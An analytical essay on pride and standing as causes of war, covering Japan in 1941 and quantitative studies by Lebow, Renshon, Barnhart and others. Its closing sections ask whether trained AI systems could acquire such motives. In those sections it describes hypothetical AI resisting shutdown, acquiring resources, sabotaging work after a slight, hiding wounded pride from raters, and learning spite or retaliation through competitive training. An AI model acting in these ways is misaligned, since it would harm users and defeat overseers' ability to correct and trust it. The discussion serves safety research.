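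The leaders also had material reasons to stay in China. If Japan withdrew under pressure, the United States might next demand that it give up Manchuria, or even Korea and Taiwan. The United States could also cut off the oil again. Even a government that didn't care about its rank might have rejected such a deal because it couldn't trust the other side to keep to it. Hara's speech isn't enough to show which motive mattered more, because the gains he wanted to protect included territory and resources and had also made Japan a great power.

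But the war in China was a strange way to seek security, because it used up the oil that Japan was afraid of losing and, as Record points out, made the country more dependent on American supplies. Leaders who cared only about security would have had a strong reason to end the war and recover their trade. Even if they worried about later American demands, they could have offered a gradual, complete withdrawal in return for a guaranteed oil supply. Japan's leaders never made that offer. Concern for rank probably explains much of this, although the army's attachment to its own war may explain some of it too.

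### Calculation, pride and service rivalry

In 1988 the political scientist Scott Sagan rejected the common view that Japan's decision was irrational. He described the decision as "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" (quoted in Record). Russett had already argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1967) that calling such decisions rational or irrational explains little, and that scholars should study the alternatives the Japanese considered.

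Sagan's account implies that Japan would attack soon after its forces were ready, because its chances of winning were falling, and that a new supply of oil could postpone the war. The historical documents fit both predictions, but they fit less well with the idea that Japan's leaders weighed all their options carefully. Record notes that the leaders refused to discuss openly what defeat would mean. They also dismissed attacking only the British and Dutch colonies, although Roosevelt would have found it hard to get Congress to declare war over those. Japanese naval leaders were convinced that the United States would fight if Britain did. They may have been right, but a government with such a poor chance of winning had good reason to look harder for a way to keep its strongest enemy out of the war.

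Record attributes Japan's decision to both pride and the threat of economic destruction. He thinks its leaders preferred a war they might lose to humiliation and poverty. Pride alone could explain why Japan refused to submit, but not why it attacked in December rather than in October or the following spring. Record explains the timing by the same falling oil stocks and naval ratios as Sagan, so the two largely agree on this point. They differ on how much pride explains why submission seemed intolerable.

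If, as Ward argues, moderates lost influence because the West refused to treat Japan as an equal, Japan's break with the West should have come in the early 1930s, when it seized Manchuria and left the League. The racial hierarchy was much the same in 1935 as in 1941, so it can't explain why Japan attacked the United States when it did.

The army's and navy's own interests provide another explanation. For decades the navy had named the United States as the main threat and the army had named Russia, and the two could never agree on priorities. Oikawa agreed to stay in the cabinet in July on the condition that the government speed up naval preparations. Having demanded resources for a war with the United States, the navy could hardly admit that it would lose one. The army, which had 700,000 troops in Manchuria, regarded the Americans as the navy's problem and saw no reason to worry about them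 as long as the navy didn't say plainly that victory was impossible.

Some naval officers did voice doubts in other settings. About two months before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, predicted that a long war would exhaust Japan and wrote, "We must not start a war with so little chance of success." He had earlier told Konoe that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in a second or third year.

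If the services' rivalry drove the decision, deadlines should have slipped when they disagreed, as happened in October. This account also best explains why so much pessimism had so little effect, since each institution left it to another to stop the war. Honor could still have played a part, because Oikawa may have kept quiet more to protect the navy's face in front of the army than Japan's face in front of the world.

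### What honor ruled out and what set the date

Concern for standing may have led Japan's leaders to reject withdrawal from China, while oil and naval strength determined when they fought. A hypothetical example shows how these factors could work together. Suppose the leaders value keeping their empire through a successful war at 1, a defeat at 0, and a withdrawal from China that restores trade at 0.5. A war has a 30 percent chance of success now and will have a 15 percent chance in a year. If the leaders don't care about standing, they withdraw, because withdrawal is worth 0.5 and war now is worth 0.3.

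If withdrawal would also lower their standing, and that loss counts as 0.3, then withdrawal is worth only 0.2 and they would rather fight now, which is worth 0.3. If they wait a year, war will be worth only 0.15, less than withdrawal, and they will have to give in. Honor therefore leads them to choose war over withdrawal, and the falling odds lead them to start it now.

A stronger concern for honor would not make Japan's leaders hurry more. If withdrawing from China meant a loss of standing that they valued at 0.4, withdrawal would be worth only 0.1 to them, and they would still be willing to fight a year later. They would attack now only because their odds were better now. If their odds were rising, the same concern for honor would let them wait, as Russia did after 1909. If a deal restored their oil and let them stay in China, they might value it at 0.6 and not fight at all, even though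 they cared about honor as much as before.

Plan B came close to testing this last case. Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil and stopped obstructing Japanese efforts in China, but it didn't ask for an apology for the embargo. At the Tokyo war crimes trial, where he had an obvious reason to seem peaceful, Tojo testified that he had told the December 1 conference that Japan would halt its military moves, even after the decision for war, if the Americans accepted its requests. But the policy adopted on November 5 similarly provided for calling off the attack if negotiations succeeded by December 1. An agreement on oil could therefore have postponed the war while leaving the question of China open.

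Military needs set a narrow range of dates for starting the war, and politics had some influence on the choice within it. The September 24 memorandum cited supplies, American rearmament, weather and the Soviet threat as reasons for the timing. At the November conference, the army chief of staff expected to conquer the Philippines within 53 days, Malaya within 100 and the Dutch East Indies within 150. If the war began in early December, Malaya would fall around mid-March and the Dutch East Indies in May. That start was about three weeks later than the chiefs had called essential in September, but it still roughly met their aim of finishing most of the campaign by mid-March.

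Honor and oil are harder to separate than the example suggests. Japan had a deadline only because it refused the terms on which it could have bought oil. When Tojo warned that Japan could become a third-class nation, he treated the fuel shortage itself as a threat to Japan's rank. A government content with a lower rank could have accepted the American terms and resumed buying oil. So honor may have been part of why the deadline mattered. But there is little sign that a new affront ever brought the deadline forward. In early October, for example, the United States declined a meeting between Konoe and Roosevelt unless the two sides first agreed on the main issues. Japan's deadline then passed, its government fell, and the new government began a review.

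### Why anger fits poorly

Japan attacked the United States more than four months after its assets were frozen. If anger had driven the decision, it would probably have struck soon after the embargo. In August its planners compared four routes for an invasion of Southeast Asia. The army favored starting in Malaya and leaving the Philippines, then an American possession, until last, to delay war with the United States as long as possible. The planners rejected this route because the Americans could use the time to fortify the islands. They did not object that it would leave the United States unpunished for the embargo. In September the navy practiced the campaign in map exercises and studied the attack on Hawaii separately and in secret.

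The Japanese government had chosen early December for the attack three weeks before it received Hull's terms. The aircraft carriers that would attack Pearl Harbor left their anchorage in northern Japan on the morning of November 26, Japanese time, before Hull handed over his note in Washington. They could still be recalled, but the attack was already under way, so the note did not provoke it. Many Japanese leaders regarded the terms as humiliating, and the note may have made it easier for doubters to agree to the war.

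Some Japanese leaders did have the overconfidence that often comes with anger. Record quotes Rear Admiral Tasuku Nakazawa, who described the United States as a disunited nation of immigrants that treated war as a sport and would lose heart after one severe blow. In a paper prepared for the September 6 conference, the military leadership admitted that the United States was very unlikely to surrender, but hoped that Japanese successes or a British collapse would change American public opinion. Such contempt made an unpromising war look more winnable. But it had been common in Japan long before the embargo, and Nagano, who argued for an early attack as strongly as anyone, told the emperor that he could not say how the war would end.

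## What studies of many wars find

Historians have studied Vienna's decision in 1914 and Tokyo's in 1941 closely because both were reckless and had terrible results. That makes them a poor guide to how wars usually start, so other researchers have looked for the same motives across many more wars. Their studies generally find that standing played a bigger role than it did in these two cases. But nobody has minutes of secret meetings for every war since the seventeenth century, so these researchers had to infer what leaders wanted from cruder evidence.

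### Lebow's count of motives since 1648

Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), tried to establish who started each major war since 1648 and why. He counted as a war any conflict between states that caused more than 1,000 deaths, declared or not, and kept those that involved at least one great or rising power. That left 94 of the roughly 150 wars between states in that period.

He then read histories of each war, and sometimes primary documents, and assigned one or more motives to the state that started it. Security covers wars that leaders began out of fear for their territory, independence or regime. Interest means seeking wealth, and standing means seeking rank among states. Revenge usually means trying to retake land lost in an earlier war. A catch-all category includes wars that subordinates started without orders, some that leaders fought for domestic political reasons, and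 Hitler's attacks on his neighbors, which Lebow thinks have no rational explanation.

| Motive | Number of wars | Share of the 94 wars | Share of the 107 motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 66% | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 20% | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 12% | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 9% | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

The numbers add up to 107 because Lebow gave some wars more than one motive. He counts the Spanish-American War of 1898 under both standing and security because he thinks the United States attacked Spain partly to establish itself as a great power and partly because yellow fever was spreading from Cuba to the Gulf states. His figure of 58 percent for standing is its share of the motives. Standing figured in 66 percent of the wars, though not always as the main reason. His later summary, *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013),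 describes it as "a primary or secondary motive" in the 62 wars.

Standing was a motive in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth. The share was highest in the nineteenth century, after the time of kings like Louis XIV, who fought for glory. Lebow argues that this happened because the middle classes took over the aristocracy's concern with honor and attached it to the nation. Wars for wealth became rarer once governments stopped believing that one country could gain wealth only at another's expense.

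Lebow also found that states that started wars fared poorly, winning 46 and losing 45. They lost eight of the nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, usually because they had expected a short fight with one weak opponent. Weak and declining states sometimes attacked great powers to recover lost territory, but they failed and often lost more land. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had to give Bessarabia to Russia in 1812 after one such war. Lebow thinks that leaders who seek honor accept risks more readily, because honor comes from facing danger, and that angry leaders ignore warnings. But leaders can also misjudge a war fought for land or safety, so a poor record doesn't show what they were fighting for.

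The biggest problem is deciding what the motive was. The historian Geoffrey Blainey doubted that any study of war aims would yield useful patterns. Lebow answers that he studies motives, which differ from aims. A government that wants a province may want it for its taxes, its fortresses or the rank that comes with a conquest. This is a fair reply, but it means a coder who knows exactly what a government demanded may still have to guess why.

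Because Lebow was arguing for standing as a motive, he says he favored other motives wherever he could when coding wars. He coded the outbreak of war in 1914 as both standing and security, although he thinks standing came first. He coded Japan's attack in 1941 as security, because of the oil embargo, but adds that there would have been no embargo if Japan hadn't invaded China in pursuit of dominance in Asia. A scholar who started with the invasion could just as well have coded the attack as standing. Lebow also warns that historians tend to interpret wars to fit their own theories, and his codings depend on their books.

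He also looked only at the states that started wars. As he points out, this makes security seem less important than it is, because the states they attacked were certainly fighting for it.

The data set is also limited because it contains no crises that ended peacefully, so Lebow's count can't show whether caring about standing made war more likely. Suppose that 20 out of 100 crises led to war, and that leaders cared about standing in 13 of those 20. If they also cared about it in 52 of the 80 peaceful crises, the share is 65 percent in both groups, and war was no more likely when leaders cared about standing. If they cared about it in only 20 of the 80, war followed in 13 of the 33 crises where standing mattered and in 7 of the 67 where it didn't, so the risk was nearly four times as high.

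### Status deficits

In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Renshon avoided this problem by comparing states that started conflicts with states that didn't. He tested whether states with less status than they could expect for their power are more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes.

He measured status by which governments sent diplomats to which others. He used a network measure, similar to the method Google developed for ranking web pages, because a plain count of embassies would treat one from Britain like one from Luxembourg. A state scores higher if many others send it diplomats, and higher still if those others have high scores. He also used an algorithm to sort states into communities whose members had dense ties to one another, on the theory that governments mostly compare themselves with their neighbors and peers.

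The deficit is the gap between this score and what the state's material power would lead it to expect. For example, a state that ranks third in its community in military and economic power but eighth in diplomatic status has a deficit of five places. The measure doesn't include leaders' own reports of whether they felt slighted. It rests on the assumption that they think power entitles them to status and notice when they don't get it.

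Renshon found that states with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start both wars and disputes, and that deficits within a state's own community mattered most. He explains this by what dissatisfied states gain from fighting, rather than by anger. Both starting a conflict and winning one raised a state's status over the next five and ten years.

Because wars are rare, a statistically significant effect may still be small in absolute terms. If a typical state starts a war once in 200 years and a large status deficit doubles the risk, a state with such a deficit will still start a war only once in 100 years. Deficits can also last for decades, as Germany's did before 1914, so they may help to identify which states are prone to fight but are much less useful for predicting when they will.

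Diplomatic ties are also a rough measure of status. Governments open embassies to trade, look after their citizens and watch their enemies, and close them to save money. They also withdraw diplomats when relations worsen, which often happens shortly before a war. In that case the approach of war causes the status deficit, not the reverse.

A third factor may also cause both a status deficit and a war. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, many governments kept recognizing the defeated Nationalists in Taiwan, so the new government in Beijing had far fewer diplomatic ties than is normal for a country of China's size. The next year it went to war with the United States in Korea. Lebow thinks Beijing intervened to protect Manchuria and the revolution, so the war may not have been about status even though it followed a status deficit. The revolution caused both the diplomatic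 isolation and the fear of an American army on the border.

Renshon expanded his argument into a book, *Fighting for Status* (2017), which four political scientists reviewed in the 2019 roundtable by Levy and colleagues. They admired the book, but several of their questions concern what the deficit measures. Barry O'Neill asked for a clearer distinction between status and power. Power can mean the ability to make others give way, or the ability to do something, such as defeat an army. Power over others is very close to status, since both involve deference, so a gap between power and status is informative only if power means the ability to do something.

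Robert Trager raised a related problem. Renshon found that dissatisfied states tend to attack states of about equal status, and that their targets are weaker, relative to themselves, than the targets of satisfied states. This pattern may reflect a strategy for gaining rank easily, but Trager wondered whether it resulted from how a status deficit is defined. A state that ranks third in power and eighth in status will usually be stronger than the other states ranked around eighth in status, so if it attacks one of them, it will be attacking a weaker state whatever its leaders intended.

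Joslyn Barnhart asked whom a dissatisfied state is trying to impress. She concluded from Renshon's own chapter on Germany before the First World War that German leaders cared almost exclusively about Britain and France. If she is right, a score based on every state in the community includes many governments whose opinion those leaders cared little about.

Renshon's best defense is that he supplemented the network data with experiments, some of them on political and military leaders, and with studies of four historical episodes: Germany's bid for world power, Russia in 1914, Britain's attack on Egypt in 1956 and Egypt's intervention in Yemen. In the experiments, ordinary people and officials took bigger risks after they were prompted to think about losing status, and flaws in the embassy counts can't explain that result. The experiments can't show that states behave the same way, but it would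 be an odd coincidence if they and the network data were both wrong in the same direction.

### Aggression after a humiliation

A status deficit can build up gradually, but Barnhart has studied what states do after a public loss. In *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression* (2016) and *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), she argued that states are especially likely to compete for status after public humiliation or disrespect, because such events provoke anger and other strong emotions. Her later book, *The Consequences of Humiliation*, develops the argument at greater length.

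The most distinctive part of her argument is that a state that has just lost to a stronger enemy can still show the world its power by defeating someone else, even if it may have no realistic chance of beating that enemy in a second war. These wars are useful evidence because the victim took no part in the humiliation and often posed no threat. Lebow's category of revenge would miss them, because he reserved it for states that attacked the enemy that had wronged them.

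France, for example, lost Alsace and much of Lorraine to Germany in 1871. Ten years later it invaded Tunisia, which had nothing to do with that war, and the politician Léon Gambetta wrote to the prime minister that France was taking back its rank as a great power. Italy waited even longer after losing to Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896, taking Libya from the Ottoman Empire in 1911. It didn't return to conquer Ethiopia until 1935.

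Delays like these fit the idea that humiliated people feel weak and wait for better odds. Barnhart thinks the grievance can last for decades, partly because politicians find it useful to keep the memory alive.

The long delay also makes the theory harder to test, because other causes can arise in ten years. France already ruled Algeria, next door to Tunisia, and complained of raids across the border. French investors had lent money to the Tunisian government, and Italy wanted Tunisia too. Bismarck encouraged the French to take it, hoping they would think less about Alsace. A government that felt no humiliation, but found that Germany now blocked it in Europe, might also have expanded where expansion was easy.

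Comparing defeated states with all others can also mislead, because only a state that fights can lose. Suppose half of all states are aggressive and start one war per decade, while the rest start one every fifty years. Each state loses half the wars it starts. Aggressive states will then make up five-sixths of those that lost a war in the last decade. In the following decade, the recent losers will start wars nearly 1.8 times as often as the other states, even though losing has not humiliated any state or changed its behavior.

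A better comparison is between states that lost to a weaker opponent and states that lost to a stronger one. Both groups lost, but losing to a weaker opponent is more humiliating. If humiliation leads to aggression, the first group should start more wars once it has recovered.

Humiliated states don't always turn to force. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, for example, interpret Soviet foreign policy under Mikhail Gorbachev as a shortcut to greatness through new ideas. A state in the Soviet Union's position might instead have attacked a weak neighbor to prove itself. Barnhart describes a tendency that depends on how else a government can win respect.

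### Southern presidents

Kathleen Powers, another reviewer in the roundtable, pointed out that some people in Renshon's experiments reacted much more strongly than others to threats to their status. But in his theory, a leader's concern for status reflects the state's, and when historians described a particular leader as obsessed with prestige, he treated that as a rival explanation. Dafoe and Devin Caughey instead focused their study on differences between leaders.

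In *Honor and War* (2016), Dafoe and Caughey compared American presidents who grew up in the South with those who didn't. About a third of presidents were Southerners. The South has a well-studied culture of honor, the same one that psychologists tested by insulting students in a corridor, so a president raised there should on average care more about looking resolute. The comparison covers international disputes since 1816, according to ScienceBlog. It produced three main results:

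- Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force.
- They lasted twice as long on average.
- They were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

These results are more informative together than separately. A president who hates to back down will use force sooner, hold out longer and outlast more of his opponents, and all three happened. Picking fights carelessly would explain using force more often, but not winning more disputes. A president who picked only easy opponents would also win more, but his disputes should be short. Dafoe and Caughey derived several such predictions from a formal model and tested them together. The number of disputes is a less useful measure, because a president known for resolve may be more willing to start disputes while other governments are less willing to start them with him.

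This design deals with reverse causation better than Renshon's does, because a war can reduce a country's diplomatic ties but can't change where the president went to school. The closest it comes to reverse causation is that voters who expect a conflict might choose a tougher candidate who happens to be a Southerner.

The study's main weakness is the small number of presidents. The United States had about forty between 1816 and the study's publication, roughly a dozen of them Southern, so a few large wars under one Southern president can change the group's average a lot. Dafoe and Caughey used a permutation test, which is suited to small numbers. In this test, researchers keep each president's record unchanged but assign the label "Southern" at random, repeating this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a gap as big as the real one.

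A permutation test can't show whether honor caused the gap. Southerners held the presidency for much of the period before 1850, when the country was taking land from its neighbors and slaveholders wanted more of it. James Polk, who grew up in Tennessee and led the country into war with Mexico, had material reasons for wanting victory. Dafoe and Caughey tried to account for this by matching Southern presidents with others who served in similar circumstances. They concluded that other features of Southern presidencies didn't seem to explain the pattern, but close matches are hard to find with only a dozen men.

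They also compared John F. Kennedy with his successor, the Texan Lyndon Johnson. This comparison holds more constant than most because the two men belonged to the same party and Johnson kept many of Kennedy's advisers. Kennedy reached a secret compromise over Cuba, while Johnson sent half a million soldiers to Vietnam. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that if he had abandoned the war, people would have seen him as a coward and his country as an appeaser. But Kennedy had also increased the American presence in Vietnam, and he was killed before he had to choose between a large war and defeat.

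I give this study more weight than the others as evidence that concern for reputation changes behavior, because a president's upbringing comes before any of the disputes and doesn't depend on what he says about them. It is weaker evidence on whether presidents value reputation for its own sake, because a president who learned as a boy to hate backing down may also have found in office that refusing to back down wins disputes.

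### Whether fighting earns prestige

Renshon thinks states gain status by fighting, and Lebow agrees for most of the period he studied. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, the great powers quickly accepted Japan as a great power, and Britain, the United States and others raised their legations in Tokyo to embassies. In Renshon's network data, a victory like this shows up as a gain in status. O'Neill's question about power applies here too, because governments may have upgraded their missions because they were wary of a country that had just sunk a Russian fleet, without admiring it any more.

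Lebow thinks the link between war and standing weakened from the late nineteenth century and ended after 1945. In his 2013 summary he wrote that starting a war, even successfully, no longer raises a state's standing and may lower it if the United Nations hasn't approved the war. His main example is the American and British invasion of Iraq in 2003. He cites a 2006 survey in 23 countries that found a strong preference for Europe to become more influential than the United States. That is suggestive, but people may already have had this preference before the invasion. He also argued that countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil now claim standing for their wealth or for what they do for others, and he expected wars for standing to become rare.

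Lebow returned to the question in *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), which covers 88 wars and military interventions since 1945. In the introduction, he reports that many governments have learned that war no longer brings status, but that the great powers mostly have not. The United States started more of these conflicts than any other country, followed by Russia. Most of the wars and interventions failed to achieve their political goals, and Lebow found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters. He sorts the conflicts into fifteen types, one of which is leaders' attempts to win recognition and greatness.

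Jonathan Mercer argued in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that seeking prestige by force was a mistake even when most people thought it worked. In his account, a victory earns prestige only if observers attribute it to something admirable about the winner, such as skill or courage. Rivals have little wish to do so, and they can say instead that the winner had more soldiers, that the loser was weak or that the winner was lucky.

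Mercer's main case is the South African War of 1899–1902, in which Britain fought two small Boer republics. British leaders believed their prestige was at stake. Britain won, but it needed almost three years and more than 400,000 troops, and much of the European public sympathized with the Boers. The British could be proud of having persevered even though foreigners could see a huge empire struggling to defeat farmers. Mercer thinks leaders often miss this difference because they take their own pride in what their country has done as evidence that others are impressed.

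This one war is a favorable case for his argument, because a slow victory over a much weaker enemy was unlikely to impress anyone. Japan's victory over Russia was much harder to explain away, since most observers had expected the larger country to win.

Mercer's argument also applies most directly to what each observer privately thinks, whereas prestige in O'Neill's sense depends on what observers believe about one another. A victory can still earn prestige if every foreign minister privately attributes it to luck but assumes the others are impressed. To show that this kind of prestige is an illusion, Mercer would need to show that observers know how skeptical the others are.

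Even if Mercer is right about the payoff, leaders may still go to war for prestige. His argument depends on their wanting it badly enough to fight for it, and he offers an explanation of why they keep doing so when they get so little in return. A critic of Lebow's codings therefore could not use Mercer to argue that the 62 wars were really about something else. Mercer might be more useful to someone trying to prevent wars, because a leader who seeks prestige only to gain influence should lose interest on learning that it brings none.

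A leader who fights to feel proud of his country has less reason to stop, since he can feel proud whatever foreigners think. The great powers in Lebow's later book could have either motive. He blames their behavior mostly on miscalculation and arrogance, and expects they could still learn. If they kept fighting for standing after clearly understanding that others would think less of them for it, that would be much better evidence of an intrinsic motive than anything in the data so far.

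## Where concern for standing comes from, and which of its sources a trained AI has

A leader who fights to feel proud acquired that motive without choosing it. He was born with a brain that makes other people's contempt hurt, he learned that respected people get their way more often, and he grew up among adults who praised some conduct and mocked the rest. An AI system has a different history, so whether it could care about its standing depends on what its training puts in place of these sources.

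Companies build today's leading AI systems in roughly two stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The scores may come from people who rate the model's answers, from a second model that predicts those ratings, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program the model wrote runs.

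### Inborn social drives

Most people dislike contempt without having to think about its consequences. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, tries to explain why in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He describes the brain as a reinforcement learning system with dozens of inborn rewards and penalties, such as those for eating when hungry and for pain. One of them, which he calls Approval Reward, makes a person feel good when someone else seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. It is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other.

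Several motives follow from this signal. A man who enjoys his colleagues' approval will claim credit for successes and blame others for failures. He will seek out people who admire him, and so seek status. He will also follow the norms of people he looks up to and shun those who break them, since this wins approval too. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where he is alone and only imagines what a friend would think. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day, and he attributes people's pride in following norms unobserved to the same signal. It may also explain why the students in Michigan were as aggressive after being insulted in an empty corridor as after being insulted in front of witnesses.

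A concern for standing that arises this way is intrinsic, because approval is itself rewarding, whatever it brings later. The biology is speculative, since Byrnes attributes the mechanism to small groups of brain cells that he only hypothesizes exist. But his argument about AI depends less on where the circuit is than on how it differs from the rewards programmers write.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. He thinks the robot would acquire something like a desire for its owner to notice it following rules, rather than pride in following them, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath. The button responds only to what the owner sees, whereas Approval Reward also responds to a person's own thoughts, so a man who merely considers cheating a friend already feels some of the friend's contempt.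 The robot's concern with appearances is instrumental and lapses when nobody is looking, so it lacks the inward side of honor, which is a person's value in his own eyes.

Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature work like the button. Programmers could try to write something closer to Approval Reward, but nobody has worked out in detail how it operates in people, and an AI does not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Byrnes therefore expects agents built by reinforcement learning to lack it unless someone deliberately puts it in. He thinks an idealized agent that maximizes a fixed goal couldn't have it. He makes an exception for language models because they imitate people who have it, and so behave to some extent as if they had it. Today's leading systems fall between his cases, since they begin as imitators and then undergo extensive reinforcement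 learning.

### Respect as a means to other ends

A system without social drives can still have a use for people's respect. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while unplugged, and it would try to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He warned against thinking of these tendencies as urges, noting that people file tax returns without feeling a drive to do so.

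Respect isn't on either man's list of goals that nearly every agent would share, but their reasoning easily extends to it. Developers check a trusted AI's work less often, and rivals may leave an AI alone if they expect it to resist. As long as an AI needs these benefits, it could act very much as if it cared about its reputation.

An AI that seized factories and computers might also seem to be seeking status when it had no interest in it. Bostrom notes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs largely for social reasons, including status. He argues that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would still acquire resources, because it could use them for almost anything, even to check repeatedly that it had met its goal.

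However, instrumental reasons can lead an agent to acquire an intrinsic motive. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent may benefit from adding to its own goals a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, and letting others see the change. Suppose an AI controls resources worth 10 and a rival can steal 4 of them. If the AI retaliated, it would lose another 2 and the rival would lose 6. After a theft, the AI would have 6 left, or 4 if it retaliated, so it would not retaliate, and a rival who knew this would steal.

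Now suppose the AI changes its goals so that punishing a thief is worth 3 to it. Retaliating after a theft is then worth 7, more than the 6 it would get by doing nothing. The rival would gain 4 from the theft and lose 6 from the retaliation, so it leaves the resources alone. The AI keeps all 10 and never has to retaliate. Dafoe and colleagues made a similar argument about people who are known to be touchy about their honor, though people can't deliberately give themselves the trait.

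This only works if rivals can see the change. Bostrom sets the same condition for a related case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will make deals with it. Humans today can't read a model's goals reliably, so a model would gain little from altering them. Developers who did detect a new desire for revenge would probably train it away. An agent that could rewrite itself might also prefer a narrower commitment that expired once it had served its purpose. But if the change had to be permanent to be convincing, the agent would go on valuing retribution after the need for deterrence had passed.

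### Human writing and the persona built on it

Bostrom accepted that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models also inherit something from people, but less directly, because developers train them on text that people wrote.

Predicting human writing requires a good grasp of pride. To continue a letter from a man who has just read an insult to himself in the newspaper, a model has to represent what he thinks he is due, who else has read the insult, and what he would lose by not responding. Its training data contains a great many examples of pride, in epics, court records and online quarrels. The data also includes writing about saints, patient nurses and people who laugh off an insult, so the model can also write as someone with no pride at all.

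A system can write as a proud man without being proud, just as a novelist can. That is less reassuring when the system also acts. Developers train the model to present one character, its persona, and then let that persona send emails, run programs and spend money. If the persona responds to a humiliating message as a proud person would, by refusing to help or quietly sabotaging the work, then its representation of pride has functioned as a motive, and the damage is the same whether or not the system feels anything.

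A concern for standing copied from people would probably include both kinds of motive, because the training data includes people who want a good name to get credit at a bank and others who would rather die than lose one. The persona would have no way of its own to separate the two, so it might defend its standing even when this brought it nothing. It might also stop defending it after a slight change in the instructions, since a model can turn into a different character far more easily than a person can. Byrnes reports that pessimists call such humanlike behavior fake, brittle or unstable and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. He takes no side, partly because he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI.

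Developers don't fully control which traits a persona acquires. A paper from Anthropic's fellows program, described in PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, reported that personas can unexpectedly develop traits such as sycophancy. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, is quoted in *The Machines Lack Honour* as saying that models always end up with a personality because they talk like people and learn from human data. She fears that a model trained to defer completely might also acquire the other traits of a person who would do anything he was told. By the same reasoning, training a model to be ambitious or competitive at work might also give it some of an ambitious person's vanity.

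It is also unclear whose standing a model would defend. Bostrom observed that software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, so a particular copy's survival may matter little to them. Thousands of copies of one model may be working at once, most of them unaware of what users say to the others. A copy that is insulted may not remember it after the conversation ends. A persona that learned about honor from people with one body and one lifelong name might take the insult as directed at itself, at the model family, or at nobody.

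### Training on human approval

Parents teach children largely by approving and disapproving of what they do, and developers train an AI in a way that sounds similar. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the AI toward answers that this model scores highly.

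The resemblance is partly superficial. Praise affects a child who already cares what her parents think, whereas the score changes the numbers inside a model so that some answers become more likely. The result could be a model that wants to help people, one that wants their approval, one that wants a high score, or one that has a collection of habits and no general aim. All four would apologize when a rater liked apologies. They would behave differently if an honest answer was sure to displease the user and no response would be scored. The model that wants to help would answer honestly, the one that wants approval would flatter, and the one that wants a high score would have no reason to do either.

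Only a model that wants approval for its own sake has an intrinsic concern for standing, and that concern may be mild. Approval isn't positional the way first place is, because two models can both please their users. When raters choose between two answers, one wins at the other's expense, but both usually come from the same model, so it has no rival to resent. A model would be more likely to learn to care about rank if its developers told it during training how it compared with named competitors and rewarded it for beating them.

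Approval training also discourages displays of wounded pride, because raters dislike answers that sulk or insult them back. The training may remove the disposition itself, or only teach the model not to show it to people who look like raters. Byrnes's robot similarly learned not to be seen breaking rules. A calm answer to an insult is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do unobserved, so researchers have had to look for less direct signs of how rejection affects it.

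*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying preferences that training has accidentally given an AI, if doing so is easy, as with a desire for high scores. It argues that refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. One of its conditions is that the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. A desire for approval looks like a good candidate, because praise is easy to give. A desire to rank above every other model would be much harder to satisfy, since a developer with two such models would have to disappoint at least one of them.

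### Competition among AI agents

In Konrad and Morath's model of war, competition can spread a desire to make rivals worse off through a population that begins without it. Something similar might happen when developers train AI agents against each other. Suppose a move in a game takes 1 point from the player who makes it and 3 from the opponent. Training will discourage the move if the training score is the agent's own points, but encourage it if the score depends on finishing ahead of the opponent.

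The size of the group also matters. If developers keep the agents that do better than the rest, then by Konrad and Morath's rule inflicting a loss of 3 is worth 3 to an agent in a group of two, 1.5 in a group of three and 1 in a group of four. An agent that loses 1 by making the harmful move therefore comes out ahead in the two smaller groups, breaks even in the group of four and comes out behind in a group of ten.

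The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict involving AI, examines in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) how spiteful behavior could become a lasting motive. It defines spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This covers a general wish to harm others as well as vengefulness and hostility toward particular groups. Vengefulness is closest to honor because it depends on what the other party did first. A wish to outrank a rival can lead to the same acts, but an AI with that wish would lose interest in harming the rival once it was clearly ahead.

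The report describes four ways in which training might select for spite. One is that spite can be a valuable commitment device, as in Shulman's argument about retribution, except that training installs the motive and the agent doesn't have to choose it. Another is that spite can be a direct proxy for behavior that scores well in some training environments. An agent that has won ten thousand games by damaging its opponent may have learned only that damage wins this game, or it may have learned to value the damage itself, in which case it would inflict damage even when there was nothing to win.

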